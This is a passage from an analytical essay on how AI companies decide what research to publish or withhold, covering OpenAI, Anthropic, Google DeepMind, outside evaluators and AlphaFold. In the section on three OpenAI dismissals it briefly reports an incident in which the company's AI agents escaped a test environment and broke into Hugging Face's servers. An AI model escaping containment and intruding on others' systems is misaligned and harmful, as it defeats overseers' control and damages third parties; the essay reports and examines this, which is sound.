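Researchers have also used their position to influence company policy. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation to working with lawmakers. The company later backed an auditing bill in California and a transparency bill in Illinois. An OpenAI investor said chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers.

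The researchers' influence is hard to measure because executives had other reasons to change course. OpenAI attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources also mention the growing political backlash against AI. But a source close to the American administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that people outside the company take the researchers' power seriously.

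In Curi's examples, researchers won changes in political spending and lobbying and could criticise their employers in public, but she reports no case involving a research paper or one in which they forced a company to publish a method. A company can tolerate a lot of opinions posted online because they give competitors nothing to copy. A paper on a training method could do it far more harm, and the researchers best placed to demand the paper's release may also own shares that would lose value.

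### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

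OpenAI and the safety team members it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over ‘abrupt’ firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Korbak said that OpenAI had explained the decision only verbally, citing the way Korbak communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

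In a joint letter, the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of its Astra model to The Information, a technology publication. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

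OpenAI's denial has some support in the three employees' earlier public statements, for which it did not dismiss them at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that on 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10 per cent. The next day Korbak wrote of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI's account of the METR connection is less consistent. The same article reports OpenAI saying that the violations included work involving an outside evaluation organisation, but a week later Forlini found that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

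Without the underlying messages, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule. The rule matters for publication because an employee who gives information to an outside evaluator may enable the evaluator to publish something the company's own reviewers would have held back, and METR did publish a detailed report on the incident. OpenAI needs some limit on what staff hand over, because an evaluator could receive trade secrets or details that help attackers. But if staff don't know where the limit is, they may share less than the company has agreed to provide. The three said the abruptness of their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak.

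### Starting a company

Some researchers start their own companies instead of choosing between employers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its first funding round raised $1.1 billion and valued it at $5.1 billion. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had already left Meta after a dispute and started Advanced Machine Intelligence. Hurd told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind's more research-minded staff were leaving to start their own companies and taking friends with them.

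At first the founders have no product to maintain, and they can choose the problems, hire people who share their taste for science and divide the computing power. Dean said that Discovery Loop might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". It is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This legal form protects directors who put research first but doesn't require them to do so, and investors can still refuse to provide more money.

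They will probably need more money. If Ineffable spent $400 million a year on staff and computing, its first round would last less than three years. Investors who bought in at a $5.1 billion valuation and hope to triple their money need the company to be worth more than $15 billion, and before it reaches that value, someone will ask what it plans to sell. Aghion and colleagues' model also predicts that researchers will lose freedom as a product gets closer.

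The field's recent history supports this prediction. Curi notes that many leading AI companies began as idealistic research laboratories that prized openness, and DeepMind was a start-up with scientific ambitions before Google bought it. A founder can postpone the conflict by keeping voting control, raising a lot of money before promising a product, or finding early income that doesn't depend on the main research. The new companies are too young to show whether any of these methods will work.

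Google is both an investor in Discovery Loop and its supplier of cloud computing. This gives the founders processors they might otherwise struggle to obtain. It also gives Google a share in whatever they discover and returns some of its investment as cloud fees. If the two companies' interests diverge, Dean's team may again have to negotiate with Google over computing power, now as a customer.

Founders also gain more control over what they study than over what they publish. Google could publish the transformer and survive because it had a large advertising business. A start-up whose value depends on one unpublished method has much less to rely on if it publishes that method.

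## Written policies on withholding research as dangerous or confidential

An employer can write secrecy into a contract without giving a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents that give reasons. Their main argument is that some findings are dangerous because they would help people cause harm or would speed up AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they are right, withholding a paper can serve the public, but a company that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals could offer the same explanation.

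### OpenAI from its Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI set out its principles in a short 2018 document called the Charter. At the time, OpenAI published most of its research and counted this among the public goods it provided. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" in future, but thought sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less. It even commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

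OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter and said OpenAI would release a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model's weights, training data or training code. The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was the right one, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

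Over the next nine months, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company used that time to study misuse and bias, monitor online forums where people might plan disinformation, and make agreements with four outside research groups, some of which received the larger models early.

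The research gave OpenAI some reasons to worry less. When Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda, but when OpenAI announced the final release, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. People on the forums had discussed misuse without writing any code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed that discussion to news coverage of GPT-2, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest the company was worried about. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

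Students at Brown University soon published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it was feasible. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but decided against it after talking to researchers. By November, other groups had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still went ahead with its last stage, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the fear "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026), but credited it with leading the company to its strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. The lack of visible misuse doesn't quite prove the worry misplaced, since the delay might have prevented some misuse. But it can't have prevented much after the summer of 2019, because a comparable model was freely available.

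OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its training hardware and computing power, its training method, and how OpenAI assembled the data. It gives competition and safety as reasons, without indicating how much each counted. In an interview with The Verge, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, called both reasons self-evident but said that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, a blog post about the interview, quotes him as saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that releasing AI openly makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful.

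OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such advisers could have said which omissions were justified by safety and which were purely commercial, but no advice of this kind seems to have become public.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman doesn't mention publishing research in his newer principles, although he promises there that OpenAI will explain when, how and why its principles change.

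### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways of training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests how well those methods work and tries to understand what happens inside a model. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in that area. The compression method from the earlier example would therefore stay secret, while the finding that the compressed chatbot repeats private text would count as alignment science.

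At first Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its product. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. The company began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic probably lost a good deal of attention and investment by waiting.

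The categories are hard to separate. Anthropic acknowledged a debate in the field over whether training with human feedback, which also has commercial value, "really" was safety research. Even studies of how models work can help people build better ones. The Stanford researchers who designed Hyena, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computing for long texts, credited progress in interpretability and cited several results from a series of papers that Anthropic publishes.

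In its document, Anthropic explains why it withholds one kind of research but doesn't promise to publish the other two. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, went further on a podcast, saying "we publish our safety research". Chris Olah, another co-founder, has described a more cautious procedure, in which staff treat no area of research as automatically safe to publish. They weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and send hard cases to a formal review for information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

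According to one secondhand account, some of Anthropic's safety work went unpublished because too few people had the context and discretion to judge papers that were probably, but not obviously, fine to release. The person who relayed this largely believed it, but would not have been surprised if Anthropic was also slower to publish work when doing so would hurt it more commercially. A shortage of reviewers can hold back a lot of work even if nobody rejects a paper. If the safety teams finish three papers a month that need expert approval and the experts can review only two, twelve papers will be waiting after a year. Researchers who see the backlog may decide that writing up their next result isn't worth the trouble.

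In the public account of its practices, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says it regularly publishes research on safety, interpretability, alignment, economic and societal effects, and attempts to make its models misbehave. It also issues a system card with each new model family and a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months. It shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research by itself. This list is fuller than the 2023 one, but it describes the company's usual practice, so a researcher whose safety paper was blocked could not use it to demand publication.

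### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping a result secret because it is dangerous depends on three premises:

1. Publishing the result would speed up a dangerous capability or make one easier to misuse.
2. Rivals, or people who would do harm with it, would not soon find it for themselves.
3. The harm that secrecy prevents is greater than the harm it causes by keeping outside researchers from checking the work and preparing defences.

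A company can easily be wrong about the danger, as OpenAI now believes it was about GPT-2. In February 2019, the digital rights group EFF complained that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to hold the model back. Outsiders can't check such a claim, and if a company makes it too often, fewer people will believe it when the danger is real. But a company can't take a model back after releasing it, so it has to decide before it has the evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company at the time, partly because people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It also argued that AI research could make lasting progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models, which would make the habit worth having even if the first warning is wrong.

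The premise about rivals is often the weakest. OpenAI's researchers did not know whether other laboratories would develop similar systems, or how quickly, and could mostly not find out how attempts to copy GPT-2 were going. Withheld work can also leak. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 before it planned to release the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. The usual reply is that even a short delay helps if somebody uses it. OpenAI wanted to limit the number of organisations that could copy GPT-2 at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what such models would do, but it never expected to prevent copies for good.

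Secrecy also slows down the people who would defend against the danger. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly to help others detect the model's text. Its own detector caught about 95 per cent of that text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. A company can reduce the delay by sharing privately, as OpenAI did with its partners, but those agreements took extensive negotiation and covered only four groups.

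An example shows how the second and third premises interact. Suppose a company's researchers discover a flaw in the software that protects bank transfers. If they publish everything, criminals can exploit the flaw after one month, and the banks, who know exactly what to fix, finish repairs after four. The banks are exposed for three months. If the researchers publish only a vague warning, the banks take eight months to replace their systems. Criminals who find the flaw on their own after three months then have five months to exploit it, which is worse than if the researchers had published everything. The vague warning is better only if criminals need more than five months to find the flaw. If the researchers instead give the banks the full details in private, repairs take four months again, and secrecy is better than publication as long as criminals need more than one month.

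A more basic objection is about who holds the secret. The blogger who quoted Sutskever thought the interview made a strong case against letting a for-profit company control AI, because anything too powerful for the public is also too powerful for a firm that answers to investors. A defender of secrecy could reply that it is safer for a few careful companies to have the technology than for everyone to have it, which may be true but is a reason to let someone inspect those companies.

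### Telling danger from commercial advantage

The greatest difficulty with all these policies is that when research seems dangerous to publish, the company usually also has a commercial reason to withhold it. As in the earlier calculation of when to publish, secrecy is worth more to the company the longer rivals would take to find the method. The argument from danger depends on the same estimate of how long others would take. A company that would profit from a secret therefore has a reason to believe that nobody else is close to discovering it, and this belief also makes secrecy look responsible.

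A company that withholds research to prevent misuse should sometimes behave differently from one protecting its lead, and outsiders can observe some of the difference. If the company is worried about misuse, it should tell the people who can repair the damage, including rivals whose products have the same flaw. A company protecting its lead would rather not tell those rivals. Sharing with a government is weaker evidence of concern about misuse, because officials can keep a secret and don't compete with the company, so a company with either motive has little reason not to share.

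A company that withholds research to prevent misuse should leave out only the details that would help an attacker, and publish those once they are no longer dangerous. A delay of the same length for every paper, such as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, makes more sense as protection against competitors, since some dangers last longer than others. A company that believes a capability is dangerous should also give something up itself, for example by restricting its own product.

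OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 looks like a sincere response to danger. The company sold no language model at the time, gave outsiders access to the larger versions, and completed the release within nine months. The omissions from the GPT-4 report look much more commercial, because OpenAI set no date for disclosing the missing details and was already selling access to the model.

But sharing research with rivals can't test a company's sincerity when the danger lies in rivals having it. When Anthropic withholds capabilities research, its stated concern is that other laboratories will build more powerful systems sooner. A sincere company and a purely commercial one would therefore both tell rivals nothing. The best remaining evidence is whether the company itself gives something up. Anthropic did so when it held back Claude's release in 2022. Today it sells products that presumably benefit from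 its unpublished methods, so it gives up little by keeping them secret beyond the scientific credit its researchers would have earned. Its stated reason may still be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Solaiman and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in 2019. Because the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide, they asked AI laboratories to try ways of discussing unpublished work with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, now offers one such channel for information about risks, and in 2026 it announced plans to include non-members. A company that reported a dangerous finding there and kept it from the public would have some evidence of its motive, provided the Forum recorded what the company had shared and when.

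### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A joint announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 allows a test of these ideas. The companies said that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can simply patch them. They don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

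The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, named no affected algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move to the newer encryption and said they would do so themselves by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

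Most of this fits the argument that publishing would be dangerous. The people who run affected systems can protect themselves without knowing what the flaw is, because the remedy is to switch to encryption based on different mathematics. The companies are also taking on extra work out of caution, by hurrying their own switch and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They don't treat all cryptography research as secret. Anthropic has released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and outside scrutiny of those papers helps people decide how much to trust the systems they are moving to.

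The government's public statements were less reassuring than the companies'. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from the little-known news site The Rupture Brief, reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, that agency and two others said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true if the threat is serious but some way off. Without the details, outside cryptographers can't tell which description is more accurate or confirm that the new standards are unaffected.

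Danger is a weaker reason for keeping timelines secret. An attacker could learn very little from a date about where a flaw lies. But competitors could learn when each company had a model capable of finding one, and the public could judge whether "promptly" was a fair description of how fast the companies told the government. The companies might answer that a date also reveals roughly which generation of model is enough, which would encourage an attacker with a similar one. That concern is reasonable, but it would justify leaving out only the model, and the companies could still give the month.

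The companies told the government, which carries less competitive risk than telling a rival. They coordinated their announcement but did not say whether they had exchanged findings, so it is unclear whether either gave its closest rival anything useful.

The statement itself gives some reason to doubt that the secret can last long. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, and the companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They also agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, withholding the methods won't stop them either and can only gain time for the switch. The secrecy is therefore most useful if organisations with far fewer engineers than OpenAI or Anthropic can also switch quickly.

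The companies gave no date for publishing the methods. They might reasonably wait until well after most systems have switched to new encryption, because the methods could still be used to decode messages recorded earlier. In the meantime, each company could publish a digital fingerprint of its full findings, a short code that reveals nothing about the document but would later prove that it had not changed. Readers could then check in 2030 what the company had known in 2026. A company with purely commercial motives would have less reason to publish a fingerprint.

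### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies also have to decide what to withhold when outside evaluators write the report. Evaluators such as METR, which investigated OpenAI's July incident, learn things the public ought to know as well as things competitors would pay for, and the two are often hard to separate.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies feared evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch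 the evaluators work and barring evaluators placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from firms new to the work while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

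The companies announced firmer terms soon afterwards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope.

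| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company may do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and firms new to the work | Anthropic has to approve the report | Review it before approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | The evaluator | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

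METR appears in two of the rows, so neither company can have barred the whole organisation from working with its rival, though either may have barred individuals. On paper, METR has more freedom to publish than most of the companies' own researchers, whose papers a manager can stop outright. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

A company without a veto can't block a report, but it can still remove the most useful part with a small redaction. Suppose an evaluator concludes that the company's compressed chatbot repeats private text because of how the company compressed it. The compression method is a trade secret, so the company strikes out the explanation. Customers still learn that the chatbot leaks private text, but other companies that compress their models the same way don't learn that theirs probably leak too. Warning them would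 be the report's most valuable contribution to safety. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps between safety findings and trade secrets do lead to arguments and redactions.

The evaluator could still say that it had found a cause and that the company had cut it from the report. Readers who know about a cut can ask a regulator to look at the full version, so the right to announce a cut may be almost as useful to an evaluator as the right to refuse it. But in its reply to Reuters, OpenAI mentioned only large cuts, and removing the explanation of a fault may take only a small one.

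A company's request to delay a report sounds milder than a redaction, and the evaluator can presumably refuse it, but the evaluator also wants access to the next model, which the company controls. Delays matter most around a launch. If OpenAI releases a model on 1 March after persuading an evaluator to hold a critical report until May, customers will have used the model for two months before they can read the report. A delay for security reasons should end when the company fixes the problem, so an agreement could require the company to state its reason in writing and set a date after which the evaluator may publish regardless.

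## Reports from Google on embargoes and the turn towards Gemini

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their reasons for withholding research, but most of what outsiders know about Google's rules comes from staff who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously. Their accounts begin in early 2023, when ChatGPT's success had left Google trying to catch up in a field its own researchers had done much to create.

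### The transformer and the rule of 2023

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is probably the most valuable research any technology company has given its competitors. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which is the "T" in ChatGPT. Google also had to compete for the people who wrote the paper. It paid more than $2 billion to bring back one of them, Noam Shazeer, along with part of the team from the start-up Character.ai, but he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

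In early 2022, when DeepMind was still separate from Google's own AI researchers, it published Chinchilla, a study that rivals could use almost immediately. Chinchilla showed that companies had trained many of the leading language models inefficiently, and explained how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. Demis Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the study would be unethical, since less careful companies could use it to build more powerful systems. DeepMind published it partly because "we weren't the only people to know". But Hassabis expected this calculation to change, and said the field might have to "start thinking about the freeloaders", meaning people and governments that read published research without contributing any.

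In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff at a meeting to hold back papers until Google had used the work in its products. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing people familiar with the meeting. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* summarises the Post's report. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and it changed its policy partly because it was concerned that they had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. It also sped up its product launches.

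Dean's rule set no fixed delay. Researchers who invented a more efficient way of producing answers could publish in the third month if the chatbot team adopted it after two, but might wait years if the team liked the method and kept postponing it. Scientists would therefore depend on the product organisation for the timing of their public credit. They would also have a good reason to help get their work into a product, which Google may have wanted as much as secrecy. Taken literally, the rule would have stopped Google from publishing any theory too abstract for a product. Google continued to publish such work, so managers can't have applied the rule to everything.

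### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI group inside its own research division. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, justified the merger by writing that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind.

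The merger gave one group of managers control over a large part of the field's most influential research. In 2022 DeepMind alone produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers, and only Google and Meta had more impact, according to an analysis reported by Sifted.

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argues that Google's profits let DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* describes his account of how the founders nevertheless spent three years trying to separate the laboratory from Google, and obtained a promise of $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman to do so. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended talks about a separate legal structure in 2021, so DeepMind had no legal means of resisting a change in its purpose when ChatGPT appeared the following year.

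Staff were still adjusting a year after the merger. *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, from PYMNTS, summarises a June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek report based on interviews with about two dozen Google employees. Some researchers were frustrated by guidelines that they felt managers had forced on them. Two people described fatigue from the pressure, which setbacks with Gemini had made worse. Hassabis said he was learning more about launching products.

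### The six-month embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication review. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

The embargo covered generative AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic". A paper about weather forecasting would presumably have been exempt. Most accounts give the delay as six months, but ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes delays of up to six months, so some papers may have come out sooner. DeepMind hasn't published a definition of "strategic", and managers could reasonably apply the word to almost any improvement in a language model.

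Authors also needed more than one approval. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary, reports that three former scientists said the laboratory was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or findings that made Gemini look weak. The second concern is separate from protecting a technique. DeepMind hasn't said publicly which staff had to agree, so outsiders can't tell whether product managers could veto a paper or only give an opinion.

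An embargo with an end date is easier on researchers than Dean's rule because they can plan around it. It can still delay publication by more than six months if it makes them miss a conference deadline. It is unclear whether the embargo replaced the 2023 rule or was added to it.

Some scientists objected because of their careers, and one called being forbidden to publish a "career killer". The restrictions were a direct reason for some people to leave. A former researcher said the laboratory now cared more about products and less about releasing research for the public good. A current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Staff also complained that teams working on Gemini had better access to resources than research teams did.

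According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Berkowitz gives a fuller version of the reply in *Shifting Tides*, a personal blog post about the report. There, DeepMind is quoted as saying that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that researchers learned early on under the new process which work they could publish, so they wasted less effort.

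Early notice that a subject is off limits would help a researcher choose between two projects. It would also make secrecy harder to see, because researchers may never write a paper on that subject. The number of papers published is also a weak defence against the charge of secrecy. If DeepMind embargoed ten papers a month for six months each, it would release none of them for the first six months and ten a month after that. Its annual total would soon look normal, even though each paper would be six months old when it was released.

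### What the anonymous accounts can establish

Seven people's accounts of the same rule are good evidence that it exists, especially when their employer responds by defending its policy. ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged the change. The many articles repeating the story don't strengthen this evidence, because they rely on the same seven people.

The seven scientists can't establish how often DeepMind blocked or delayed papers. If each knew of two different blocked papers and the laboratory published 400 a year, those 14 would be about 3 per cent of the papers it published or blocked. The true share could be much higher, since seven people see only a small part of a large organisation, or lower if they spoke to a reporter because their experience was unusually bad. They also can't be certain why a manager refused a paper unless the manager told them.

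Two named people have also supported parts of the account. One is Nicholas Carlini, who joined Google Brain in 2018, studied the security of AI models and co-wrote the paper on private text that Google's lawyers had changed. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), published about a month before the Financial Times report, explained the decision to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through, whatever the rules said. He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised the managers who dealt with researchers day to day.

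Carlini wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and wanted scientists to write papers without a press officer's enthusiasm or a lawyer's hedging. According to Carlini, the leadership shared neither belief. These complaints don't depend on the embargo, since a paper on a security flaw needn't reveal anything about how to build a better model, so the difficulty seems to have extended beyond commercially valuable methods. However, Carlini left out the details of the internal dispute and was moving to a competitor. Carlini thought Anthropic agreed with Carlini about publishing security research, but admitted receiving assurances that another recruit might not get.

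Hassabis has confirmed the general move towards less openness. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure companies could no longer share some things as openly, which was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint, since the head of the laboratory had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. He also thought that less open research was one of the things slowing the field down. People at other leading laboratories, however, had told Albergotti that researchers change jobs so quickly that companies might as well publish, which would mean that the embargo annoys DeepMind's scientists without keeping many secrets.

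### AlphaFold before and after a drug company

AlphaFold is a useful test of how much commercial interests affect what DeepMind releases, because DeepMind developed one version before Alphabet had a company that depended on such work and another afterwards.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 dominated the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in which programs predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. DeepMind let scientists download the code and the model, and by 2022 it had predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins and put the results in a free database.

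At the time, DeepMind had little to lose by giving AlphaFold away. Google sold no medicines, so competitors couldn't use AlphaFold to take its customers, and the scientific prestige was enormous. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Even so, the decision reportedly caused friction inside Google because it earned so little money directly, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

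In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of DeepMind. Researchers from both organisations wrote *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which described a system that could also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The journal Nature published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code.

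| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Open | Withheld | Free for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Open | Withheld | For academics, on request |
| Access to predictions | Free database of more than 200 million | Website with a limit of ten a day | Website, or the scientist's own computer |

Instead of the code, Nature printed pseudocode, an outline of the steps that a programmer would still have to turn into working software. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues estimated that this would take months. They objected that the website didn't let scientists test new drug-like molecules, although predictions about such molecules were among the paper's central claims. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that a paper with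 so little detail belonged on a company website. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers matters such as biosecurity when deciding (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). One commenter on the article preferred restricted papers to companies keeping their discoveries to themselves. That is a serious argument if requiring code would make companies stop publishing. But Nature's prestige was also valuable to DeepMind, so the journal may have had more bargaining power than it used.

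The company at first said that the website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature news report quoted by Human Progress. After more than 500 people signed the letter, some of the AlphaFold 3 authors promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The company released the code and weights that November. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that the code's licence still forbids commercial use.

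The change between the two versions is hard to explain without Isomorphic Labs. Both systems came from the same research programme and won DeepMind a great deal of scientific credit, but a competing drug company could have used the second against Alphabet's own business. DeepMind published enough of the method for its scientists to get credit and withheld what a competitor could use immediately. This was almost a year before the Financial Times reported the embargo, and the subject was outside the race to build chatbots. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web in 2025 that projects of AlphaFold's importance were unlikely to come out so readily under the new rules, though AlphaFold 3 had already come out less readily under the old ones.

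The restrictions probably protected Isomorphic for only a short time. Ouyang reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted an equivalent that companies could use too, and that by the end of 2024 they had released Boltz-1, a fully open model. If outsiders can rebuild a method from a paper within a year, its owner gains a modest lead, though drug companies may have valued those months highly.

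The protest worked partly because scientists could see what was missing from the published paper and the limited website. Under an embargo they have neither, so they can't demand the code for a paper they don't know about.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

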